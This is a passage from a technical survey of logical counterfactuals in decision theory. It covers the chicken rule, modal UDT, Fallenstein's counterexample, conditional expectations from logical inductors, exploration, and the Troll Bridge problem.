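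This objection fails against the version with an oracle. If PA proves that choosing 10 leads to a contradiction, it proves "A() ≠ 10", and the rule applies however PA proves it. The objection works against the bounded version, which may find the proof of the spurious utility a few lines before reaching "A() ≠ 10". Continuing the search for "A() ≠ 10" slightly beyond the length of the utility proof fixes this. But the post mainly objects that the rule is "a hack" that rules out one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals.

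### A repair that also selects the worlds

In step 2, Slepnev's agent still treats a counterfactual as a provable implication, so the chicken rule looks like a repair to that account rather than a rival. However, the rule strongly affects which possible worlds the agent consults.

If PA does not refute "A() = a", there is a model of PA in which the agent takes a. With the chicken rule, such a model exists for every action. Another comment under Slepnev's post describes this as a way of constructing counterfactual worlds, since adding "A() = a" to PA gives a consistent theory of the consequences of each action.

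The models are peculiar, though. If PA proves a utility for every action, then any model in which the agent takes an action that it does not take in reality is also one in which it is "provable" that it doesn't take that action. To see why, take a model in which the agent returns such an action a, and suppose that step 1 did not fire there. Every real proof also exists in the model, so step 2 found the same utilities as in reality. It found no others, because two utilities for one action would have made step 1 fire. Step 3 then chose the same action as in reality, which was not a. So step 1 must have fired, and "PA proves A() ≠ a" is true in the model.

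The levels used to analyse modal UDT, where □φ is true at a level if φ is true at all lower ones, show which worlds these are in the 5-and-10 problem:

| Level | Agent checks "A() ≠ 5" first | Agent checks "A() ≠ 10" first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the 5 (rule fires) | takes the 10 (rule fires) |
| 1 | takes the 10 (rule fires) | takes the 5 (rule fires) |
| 2 and above | takes the 10 (by comparison) | takes the 10 (by comparison) |

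An agent that checks the 5 first takes it only in models where PA is inconsistent. An agent that checks the 10 first takes the 5 only in models where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. The payoff is 5 in both cases, because U() depends only on the action.

With a second agent, the order in which agents check their actions can change the result. Suppose two agents with the rule play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and differ only in that the first checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first. At level 0 the rule makes the first agent defect and the second cooperate, so they get 3 and 0. PA cannot prove anything that is false at level 0, so the only utility it could prove for the first agent's defection is 3, and the only one for the second agent's cooperation is 0.

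If the first agent reached step 3, it would defect and, since PA is sound, get 3. That would require the second agent to cooperate, but the second agent never chooses an action worth 0 over defection, which yields at least 1. So the first agent gives up in step 2. Two exact copies would have cooperated, and it is hard to see why the order of a check that never succeeds should make this difference.

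The commenter who saw a construction of counterfactual worlds in the rule soon had doubts about it. One could get similar worlds by replacing A() with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse. But this requires finding every copy of A() in the universe, which would already solve the problem. An agent with the chicken rule makes itself hard to analyse, so nobody has to alter the universe from outside.

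The chicken rule works only for agents that contain it. There is still no model in which a program that always returns 5 returns 10, so the rule repairs first-person counterfactuals but not third-person ones.

### Whether an agent can do without it

Benson-Tilsen asks whether the rule is necessary as well as sufficient for agents that use an oracle to go down a list of possible utilities for each action. These agents store the first utility that the action provably implies, then take the action with the highest stored utility, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

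Let uᵢ be the true utility of action aᵢ and fᵢ the first utility on its list. As before, the agent stores fᵢ if PA proves that it does not take aᵢ, and otherwise stores uᵢ. Benson-Tilsen defines two relations between actions, using the same tie-break throughout:

- aₖ **dominates** aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ are both greater than fᵢ.
- aₖ is **safe** if it dominates every action with a higher true utility and no action with a lower true utility dominates it.

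The central lemma is that the agent takes only safe actions. Suppose a worse action aᵢ dominates aₖ. If PA proves that the agent does not take aₖ, the agent stores fₖ for aₖ. It stores either fᵢ or uᵢ for aᵢ, both greater than fₖ, so it does not take aₖ. PA proves this implication, □(A() ≠ aₖ) → A() ≠ aₖ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves A() ≠ aₖ.

Now suppose the agent takes aₖ even though aᵢ is better. It cannot have stored uᵢ, so it stored fᵢ, which is less than uₖ. PA can verify that the agent stored fᵢ. If fₖ were less than fᵢ, PA could use Löb's theorem as before to prove that the agent doesn't take aₖ. So aₖ dominates aᵢ. Benson-Tilsen then shows that there is always exactly one safe action, which determines what the agent does.

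With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when it dominates the better one. This happens when the first utility on the better action's list is lower than both the true utility of the worse action and the first utility on its list. Some examples with payoffs of 5 and 10:

| Payoffs (u₁, u₂) | First on the lists (f₁, f₂) | Action taken | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 5, 0 | a₁ | 5 |
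| 5, 10 | 0, 0 | a₂ | 10 |
| 10, 5 | 0, 0 | a₂ | 5 |
| 5, 10 | 10, 10 | a₂ | 10 |
| 10, 5 | 10, 10 | a₁ | 10 |

The first row shows the familiar failure. Starting both lists with 0 gives the right action in one universe, but only because the tie-break favours a₂, and it gives the wrong action when the payoffs are swapped. Starting both lists with 10 gives the right action in both cases.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the agent is guaranteed the highest available payoff only if every list starts with the best possible outcome, or with a formal symbol ∞ that is greater than every number. If aᵢ is the action with the lowest fᵢ and some possible payoff y is greater than fᵢ, then in a universe where another action pays y, that action dominates aᵢ, so the agent never takes aᵢ, however much it pays.

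Starting with ∞ amounts to playing chicken. No action yields ∞, so PA proves that an action implies ∞ only if PA proves that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then store ∞ and take an action that PA proves it does not take.

The last step of the proof assumes that payoffs can be arbitrarily large. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, an agent with two actions and f = (10, 5) also gets the highest available payoff in every universe because of the tie-break. So "only" is slightly too strong when there is a best outcome.

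The basic idea does not depend on lists. Suppose an agent would not take action *a* if it found that it provably does not take *a*, whatever else it found. If PA can verify this from the agent's code, Löb's theorem gives a proof that the agent does not take *a*. The proof does not depend on the utility of *a*, so it applies equally in a universe where *a* has the highest utility. To avoid this, an agent must be disposed to take *a*, in at least some circumstances, when it provably does not take *a*.

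The result covers only extensional problems, where the outcome depends on which action the agent takes and not on how the agent chooses it, and PA must also be able to prove the utility of every action. This excludes chance, uncertainty about the universe, and most cases in which other agents also search for proofs. Benson-Tilsen points out that an agent in an extensional universe could avoid the difficulty entirely by asking how much utility other programs would get there. We study A() itself to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction, and we can infer little from the theorem about how well the chicken rule serves them in universes where this ability matters. Benson-Tilsen describes the result as "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may have to limit their self-knowledge.

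### Fallenstein's counterexample

An agent that plays chicken judges the actions it doesn't take by worlds in which they are "provably" not taken, so it should misjudge them in a universe that treats those worlds differently. Fallenstein constructed such a universe, and *Third-person counterfactuals* warns about this kind of case.

There are two actions and three outcomes, with outcome 1 the best. Action 2 always gives outcome 2. Action 1 gives outcome 1, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives outcome 3:

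- U₁ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁
- U₂ ↔ A₂
- U₃ ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

Action 1 seems clearly better, because an agent could get outcome 3 only by taking an action that PA proves it does not take. PA is sound, so no agent ever does this. A program that takes action 1 without any reasoning gets the best outcome.

Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2, because PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁. The proof goes as follows:

1. PA proves A₂ → U₂, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof of A₁ → U₁ or of A₁ → U₂.
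2. Suppose it found a proof of A₁ → U₂. Outcome 2 requires action 2, so PA proves ¬A₁.
3. Suppose it found a proof of A₁ → U₁. By the definition of U₁, PA proves A₁ → ¬□¬A₁.
4. Now assume □(A₁ → □¬A₁). In the case described in line 3, PA then proves that A₁ implies both □¬A₁ and its negation, so again PA proves ¬A₁.
5. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, which therefore proves □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → (A₁ → □¬A₁). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁.

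If the agent took action 1, PA would prove that the agent does not take it, which is impossible because PA is sound. So the agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome.

The levels show what goes wrong, and they also show that changing the order in which the agent considers its actions does not help:

| Level | Action 1 considered first | Action 2 considered first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, outcome 3 | action 2, outcome 2 |
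| 1 | action 2, outcome 2 | action 1, outcome 3 |
| 2 and above | action 2, outcome 2 | action 2, outcome 2 |

In each column, the agent takes action 1 at only one level, where it gets the worst outcome. Slepnev's agent with the explicit rule has the same two columns.

A stronger theory helps only if the agent considers the actions in the right order. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the universe still refers to proofs in PA. If the agent considers action 1 first, it takes action 1 at every level and gets the best outcome. If it considers action 2 first, it still takes action 2. Adding more consistency axioms of the same kind only moves the misleading world to a higher level.

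For the agent that uses PA, the definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* does not reveal the problem. PA proves A₁ → U₃ and does not prove ¬A₁, so under this definition action 1 leads to the worst outcome. Action 2 leads to the middle one, so the pair is fully informative and modal UDT counts as optimal. This example is more damaging than a universe in which PA proves no such implications, because there the counterfactuals at least count as ambiguous.

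A defender of the definition could reply that any world in which A₁ is true has false arithmetic somewhere, and that no one has said which falsehoods are allowed. But the definition selects particular falsehoods because of a rule designed to block bad proofs, not to describe what action 1 would bring about. *Troll Bridge* makes a similar complaint about an agent that rejects an action because taking it would indicate "its own insanity".

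### Blocked self-knowledge and the temptation to delete the rule

Benson-Tilsen raises two more general objections to the chicken rule. The agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

The first objection also concerns other programs. If PA cannot prove that the agent will refrain from an action, neither the agent nor anyone else who relies on PA can predict its choice. A predictor that rewards the agent only after finding a PA proof that the agent will make the right choice will never reward it. Someone who reasons in a stronger theory can still use the fact that PA is sound to work out what the agent does.

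The rule is useful because its presence limits what PA can prove, even though it never fires and so looks safe to delete. Without it, the agent may find a spurious theorem and act on it. An agent deciding whether to delete the rule would therefore have to compare what it would prove with and without the rule, and Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would reach the right conclusion.

A natural reply is that modal UDT has no chicken rule to delete, because its best-first search serves the same purpose, as Soares and Fallenstein show. The search also permits more self-knowledge. When modal UDT considers the 10 first in the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves that it takes the 10, which an explicit chicken rule would never allow.

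This only partly answers the objections. If modal UDT considers the 5 first, PA still cannot prove which action it takes. An agent that can rewrite itself could change its search order as easily as it could delete the explicit rule. The method also needs a best outcome to start from, whereas the explicit rule works even if payoffs have no upper limit. In Fallenstein's universe, modal UDT makes the same mistake as an agent with the explicit rule.

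The rule is also hard to extend to agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. If such an agent can prove it will not take an action, that action has probability 0, so expectations conditional on it are undefined. The obvious counterpart to the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning such probabilities, this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal. The more common counterpart is exploration, taking every action with some small frequency.

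## Conditional expectations from a logical inductor

An agent often has to choose before anyone could prove what its actions lead to. Probabilities would help, but standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logic, because if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true claim about the digits of π, an ideal Bayesian is as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that reasoners with limited computing time can meet. The third account of logical counterfactuals uses the conditional expectations of a reasoner that meets this standard.

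### Prices for sentences

One can picture a logical inductor as a market that gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.70 works like a probability of 70%. A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems, which by day n might include, for example, every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

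A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day based on their prices. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each share once the theorem is published, and risks only the money it spent before then. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars and are worth at least 10.

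Formally, a logical inductor is a market with computable prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of truth values that is consistent, under propositional logic, with the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that stable prices exist even for self-referential sentences. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, χ is true and its shares are underpriced. Otherwise χ is false and its shares are worthless. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, no price would be stable. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues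 use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find such prices for a combined trader, which includes more of the polynomial-time traders each day and keeps each within a budget. This gives a computable logical inductor for any deductive process.

### What the criterion guarantees

The absence of exploitation implies that the price of every sentence converges, and that the limits form a coherent probability distribution in which theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0. Also, if a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its proof appears only much later. If distant digits of π look random to every fast method, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 before the digit is computed.

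Sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as "PA is consistent", have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor also eventually assigns accurate prices to statements about its own current prices. If a sentence like χ uses a threshold p instead of 0.50, its price approaches p.

All these results concern limits. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no computable bound on how long convergence takes. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a single decision, so researchers usually study an agent that faces an endless series of similar ones.

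### The inductor conditional

Let Aₙ be the agent's action on day n and Uₙ the resulting utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ) / Pₙ(ψ), as in ordinary probability theory. The inductor conditional is then

Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a] = (1/n) · Σᵢ Pₙ(Uₙ > i/n | Aₙ = a), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

The expectation of Uₙ is the average of the probabilities that Uₙ exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, which approximates the usual expected value. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible utility by its price and adding the results, is unreliable early on because prices can be inconsistent. Before the prices reflect that Uₙ has only one value, several values might have high prices.

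The agent computes this number for each action and takes the action for which it is highest. Suppose that "Aₙ = 5" costs 0.20, "Aₙ = 5 and the agent gets 5 dollars" costs 0.18, and "Aₙ = 5 and the agent gets nothing" costs 0.02. The expectation for taking the 5 is then (0.18 × 5 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.20 = 4.50 dollars. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues for using conditional expectations here on the grounds that an agent with any other counterfactual expectations can be led into bets it is sure to lose.

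A logical inductor's conditional expectation gives an estimate of an action's utility before anything is proved, whereas provable implication gives either a definite utility or none. Suppose an action pays 10 dollars if some very distant digit of π is a 7. No real agent could search long enough to find a proof of what the action pays, but the inductor's conditional expectation is about 1 dollar.

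Graded answers also help where no proof exists. Modal UDT found no provable implications in the universe that returns 0 if PA proves its own inconsistency and otherwise returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. A logical inductor assigns "PA proves its own inconsistency" a probability q between 0 and 1. If q is the same given either action, the expectations are 5(1 − q) and 10(1 − q), so action 2 is better for any such q.

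This approach runs into difficulty when the agent's own actions become predictable. If the agent always takes the 10, then "Aₙ = 5" is a sequence of refutable sentences and its price approaches 0. The inductor conditional for taking the 5 is then a ratio of two prices that both approach 0, and the inductor's guarantees do not constrain that ratio. Garrabrant and colleagues list counterpossible questions among their open problems. Until a proof of Fermat's last theorem appears, the prices have to allow for its being false. If the proof takes a long time, the conditional prices for what would follow from its being false are probably reasonable, but no theorem guarantees this.

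When the price of ψ is exactly 0, *Logical Induction* sets every probability conditional on ψ to 1, mainly for convenience in the proofs. An action with price 0 would therefore get the highest possible expectation, and the agent would take it, much as under the chicken rule. This convention does not help when the price is very small but positive.

### Bets that the market refunds

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) shows that relying on the ratio can lead an agent to the worse choice. The agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and takes the 5 only if its inductor's conditional expectation is higher for taking the 5 than for taking the 10. For some logical inductors, it settles on the 5.

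The construction uses conditional contracts, which are bets that the market cancels and refunds if their condition turns out false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. Suppose the price of "Aₙ = 10" is 0.02 and the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" is 0.018. The trader buys one share of the second sentence and sells 0.9 shares of the first. It pays 0.018 and receives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the contract costs nothing. These are the possible results:

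| What the agent does | Share bought | Shares sold | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the 10 and gets nothing | +1 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Takes the 10 and gets 10 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on such contracts.

1. Its purchases hold the two prices at 0.018 and 0.02, so the probability of getting nothing, given that the agent takes the 10, is 0.9.
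2. The inductor conditional for taking the 10 is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar.
3. The trader also bets, correctly, that taking the 5 yields 5 dollars.
4. The agent compares 1 with 5 and takes the 5.
5. The contracts about the 10 are void. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

Other traders may correctly predict that taking the 10 pays 10, but they don't have enough money to move the price. They can't earn enough by betting against the rich trader, because the market refunds both sides' bets.

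None of this violates the criterion. PA refutes "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0", so the price of that sentence must approach 0, and it does. It can fall from 0.018 to 0.0018 while the price of "Aₙ = 10" falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and their ratio stays at 0.9. Garrabrant compares the result to the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents, which also hold only because the agent avoids the action.

The argument shows that some logical inductors mislead the agent, but not that typical ones do. A reply under the post defends this worst-case approach on the grounds that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely.

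Another comment points out that the 5-and-10 problem itself is easily solved by requiring the prices to be propositionally consistent and to give probability 1 to everything already proved. "Aₙ = 10 → Uₙ = 10" can be proved quickly from the code of U(), so the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" must be exactly 0. The obstacle therefore matters when the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions in time and has to generalise from experience, but those are the cases in which one would want an inductor.

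Changing what the traders bet on does not obviously help. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme that computes a separate set of prices for each possible action. Each trader receives an action as input and makes bets that assume the agent takes it. Once the agent has acted, the scheme settles only the bets for the actual action, so the traders never lose money on their bets for the other actions. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

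### Exploration and its two costs

The usual remedy is to make the agent take every action now and then, because the contracts are void unless the agent really takes the action. It would not be enough for the market to assign each action at least some small probability, which a reader of Garrabrant's post asked about.

The agent can explore without a source of random numbers. Let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ today is below ε", for some small ε, and let the agent explore whenever Sₙ is true. The result about self-referential sentences implies that the price of Sₙ approaches ε and that no fast trader can reliably predict when the agent will explore.

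If the agent explores by taking the 10 on 1% of days, a trader with 1,000 of the contracts above loses 900 dollars on each of those days. The price of "Aₙ = 10" also stays near 0.01 or higher, so as the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" approaches 0, its ratio to the price of "Aₙ = 10" does too. Garrabrant reports that the exploring agent learns to take the 10 on all but a small proportion of days.

The first problem with exploration is that some actions are disastrous. An agent that explores such an action once in every 10,000 decisions will take it about 100 times in a million decisions. The chicken rule avoids this problem because it is never triggered. An inductor agent has to take the actions it explores, because its evidence comes from what actually happens.

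Garrabrant considers the second drawback more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it has the highest expectation or because exploration was triggered, and the rest of the world may respond differently in the two cases. For example, the two kinds of choice may take different amounts of time to compute, and one may be easier to predict than the other.

An agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 against an opponent of similar computing power that tries to copy the agent's move. If both cooperate at first, each gets 2. The opponent can't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so it cooperates on those days too, and the agent gets 3. The agent learns that defection has a higher payoff and starts to defect deliberately. The opponent then learns to expect defection, and each gets 1. Exploratory cooperation won't restore cooperation, because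 the agent gets 0 when it tries it.

Garrabrant's clearest example rewards the agent for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor has the same information as the agent, and its prediction is simply the agent's own price for "Aₙ = 5", which we can call p. With illustrative amounts, suppose the agent receives the money it takes plus 100p dollars. It can look up p before it acts, and neither a deliberate nor an exploratory action changes that day's p. The inductor conditionals therefore approach

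- 5 + 100p for taking the 5, and
- 10 + 100p for taking the 10.

Taking the 10 pays 5 dollars more than taking the 5, whatever p is, so the agent takes the 10 except when it explores. If it explores by taking the 5 on 1% of days, p approaches 0.01 and the agent gets 10 + 1 = 11 dollars on a typical day. An agent that took the 5 on 99% of days would typically get 5 + 99 = 104 dollars.

A causal decision theorist could say that the agent made no mistake, because taking the 5 on any given day would have cost it 5 dollars. Garrabrant regards the case as essentially Newcomb's problem and counts the lost reward as a failure. They would disagree about what to hold fixed. If only today's action were different, p would stay the same, but if the agent's general behaviour were different, p would change too. Exploration gives data only about the first supposition.

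UDT uses the second by choosing a policy in advance. Garrabrant's other obstacle is that nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor. A Bayesian can go back to the prior it updated from, but a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from updating a prior in that way.

In Garrabrant's example of this, an agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars. It knows a random bit b, which a much more powerful predictor does not. If b = 1, the agent also receives a large reward, say 100 dollars, provided the predictor expects that it would take the 5 if b were 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b = 0 and the 10 when b = 1, which earns (5 + 110) / 2 = 57.50 on average. But the agent always takes the 10 and earns 10, because it gains nothing from the prediction when b = 0, and when b = 1 it can't change what it would have done if b were 0. If it had not yet learned b, it would want to commit to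 the best policy.

### Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail

Exploration makes it possible to define inductor versions of EDT and CDT. Inductor EDT uses expected utility given the action, while inductor CDT also conditions on the agent exploring. An exploratory action is meant to work like a randomised experiment, breaking any correlation between the action and its causes. If utility depends only on the action, and different actions have different utilities, both versions learn to take the best action.

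Inductor EDT and inductor CDT unexpectedly agree about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor uses the agent's own price p for "the agent takes one box" and puts 1,000,000 × p dollars in the opaque box. Inductor EDT then expects 1,000,000p dollars from taking one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 from taking both, so it takes both, as does inductor CDT. If the predictor instead always knows the action, including on exploration days, taking one box always brings 1,000,000 dollars and taking both always brings 1,000, so both agents take one box.

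XOR blackmail is a case in which the textbook version of CDT seems to do better than EDT. A disaster with probability 1% would cost the agent 2. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent, and sends a letter asking for a payment of 1 if exactly one of the following is true:

- the disaster has happened;
- the agent will pay if it receives the letter.

EDT pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there was no disaster. CDT refuses, because paying does nothing to prevent one. An agent that refuses gets the letter only after a disaster and loses 0.02 on average. An agent that pays gets it in the 99% of cases without a disaster and loses 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 on average.

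Inductor CDT pays because, whenever it receives the letter and explores, it loses 1 if it pays, as there has been no disaster, and 2 if it refuses, as there has been one. Exploration doesn't help because the blackmailer foresees it. If the blackmailer knew only the probability the agent assigned to paying, the letter would be the same evidence of a disaster whether or not the agent paid, and both versions would refuse.

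| Problem | What the other party knows | Inductor EDT | Inductor CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | the agent's price | takes both boxes | takes both boxes |
| Newcomb | the action | takes one box | takes one box |
| XOR blackmail | the agent's price | refuses | refuses |
| XOR blackmail | the action | pays | pays |

The results depend on whether the other party knows more about the action than the agent does, not on which version the agent uses. One explanation is that a logical inductor learns its own general behaviour. Once the agent knows p, its action gives it no more evidence about a prediction based only on p. The textbook claim that EDT takes one box assumes that the action is still evidence about the prediction, which depends on what the agent already knows.

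Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who expects to choose it. Inductor agents tend towards ratifiable choices because they learn what they usually do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward each action brings. If such an agent converges to a policy in a Newcomb-like problem, that policy is ratifiable. The effect therefore does not seem limited to logical inductors and may occur wherever an agent learns the value of its actions by trying them.

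The method of exploration can also change the result. A natural counterpart to the chicken rule tells the agent to do something else whenever it is more than 99% sure what it will do. Suppose the disaster in XOR blackmail has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the agent would pay in at least 1% of rounds. Out of 100,000 rounds, it would receive at least about 1,000 letters because it was going to pay and about one because of a disaster. When it saw a letter, it would be over 99% sure that it was going to pay, so the rule would make it refuse. The agent therefore can't pay that often. It refuses in most rounds, which is the better policy, but it does so because the rule stops it from paying when it is too sure that it will.

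The same rule hurts the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one after seeing the large one full. If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, it would become almost certain that it takes one box then, and the rule would make it take both. The predictor foresees this, so after some point the large box is always empty. An exploring agent also fails at Troll Bridge, where the outcome depends on the agent's reasons for acting.

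### Scoring agents on their counterfactuals

Another proposal counts accurate counterfactuals as part of success. In each round, the agent gives a probability distribution over utility for every action. With a small probability, the set-up picks an action at random. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the agent's distributions. The agent's score depends on how much utility it gets and on how closely the distribution for the chosen action matches the utilities that follow.

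The agent receives an observation and an accurate prior that covers its own behaviour. The observation may reveal whether this is an exploration round. A simple agent ignores the observation and conditions the prior on each action. Exploration gives every action a positive probability, so the conditional distributions are well defined, but the agent loses any other information in the observation. If it updates on the observation first, it may learn that this is not an exploration round. All actions but one then have probability 0, and conditioning on them is undefined, as it was for an agent that knew its own output.

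The proposal leaves open what a better agent would do. Its accuracy test also can't check the distributions for actions the agent doesn't take when the observation rules out exploration. The agent could predict that all of those actions would be terrible without losing any accuracy, and only the utility part of the score could reveal the mistake. In an ordinary learning problem, exploration is worthwhile because it provides information for later rounds. Here it is also supposed to give meaning to a question about the current round, but it can't do that once the agent knows it isn't exploring.

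### Leaving untaken options without a value

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question by giving untaken options no reward at all. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to satisfy two conditions:

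- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose the rewards in the 5-and-10 problem are 0.5 and 1, and one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 1. Taking the 10 always yields 1, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting this hypothesis and can estimate a reward below 1 only finitely often. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must then approach 1, so it must take the 10 almost always.

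The rich trader's strategy does not work here, because a hypothesis can recommend the 5 and promise 0.5 but cannot bet that the 10 pays badly. The agent can dismiss a promise about the 10 only by taking the 10 and receiving less than promised.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A small allowance lets even a failed hypothesis eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks to 0. These tests replace random exploration, and failed promises become rare. But each test is a real action, so a hypothesis that keeps promising high rewards from a harmful action will keep getting tested.

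Oesterheld and colleagues use a case called the Simplified Adversarial Offer to show why their theory leaves out counterfactual rewards. Option a₀ pays 0.5. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent takes a₀, the description of the problem implies that a₁ was worth 1, yet the agent gets 0 every time it takes a₁. Many theories of learning measure an agent by its regret, the difference between its reward and what another option would have paid. A deterministic agent can't keep its regret low in this problem, but under their theory it learns to take a₀.

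An agent could reduce its regret by choosing at random, but the authors find it implausible that rationality requires this. They also point out that minimising regret can mean minimising the reward the agent actually receives. For similar reasons, they reject maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities and adding exploration to make it work.

In Newcomb's problem their agents learn to take one box, since the hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1,000,000 dollars for doing so turns out to be right. The authors say that their agents generally make the same choice as EDT in simple cases of this kind, although the agents don't calculate conditional expectations. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem shows only that this is possible. It allows almost any pattern of play that gives both agents more than they could guarantee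 for themselves.

The theory therefore does not determine what A() would have got by returning 5. It offers a way to choose well without knowing this, at least in the long run. That may be enough for someone who wanted counterfactuals only to make good decisions, but anyone who thinks the original question has a correct answer will find that the theory addresses a different one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps conditional beliefs about every action but gets them from a prior instead of experiments. Its agents consider many possible "universes", each describing the agent together with its surroundings. An agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its action can be evidence about other agents. The prior favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than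 one with two unrelated agents, so the agent initially expects others to resemble it.

The paper connects this reasoning with EDT. An agent that recognises an exact copy of itself cooperates with it in a prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence about the copy's. The exploring inductor agent lost cooperation because its exploratory defections were uncorrelated with the opponent's move, whereas this agent's model includes the correlation from the start.

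An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those it considers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents reach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including those about itself. But only predictions about what actually happens are sure to converge. Suppose an agent always takes the 5 and considers two universes, one in which taking the 10 would pay 10 and one in which it would pay nothing. If the two are otherwise alike, they assign the same probability to everything the agent ever observes, so its observations never change the odds between them.

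## Test cases that count against all three

Best-first search, the chicken rule and exploration all give an agent some basis for judging actions it will not take. In the decision problem Troll Bridge, these devices work against the agent. Sam Eisenstat found the main results, and Abram Demski wrote them up in *Troll Bridge*.

### The bridge and the troll

An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, the stream is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA, in which the agent searches for proofs, is inconsistent. Here is the problem with a simple agent that has a halting oracle:

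```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is consistent:    return 10
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent:  return -10
    if A() = stay:                          return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":  return cross
    otherwise:                              return stay
```

PA is consistent, so a program that always crossed would get 10. This agent stays, and PA proves that crossing leads to −10. Let X be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

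1. Assume that PA proves X, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10". Since PA also proves X, it proves "A() ≠ cross".
3. PA can check the proof that the agent found and work out from the code that the agent crosses. So PA also proves "A() = cross".
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if PA proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

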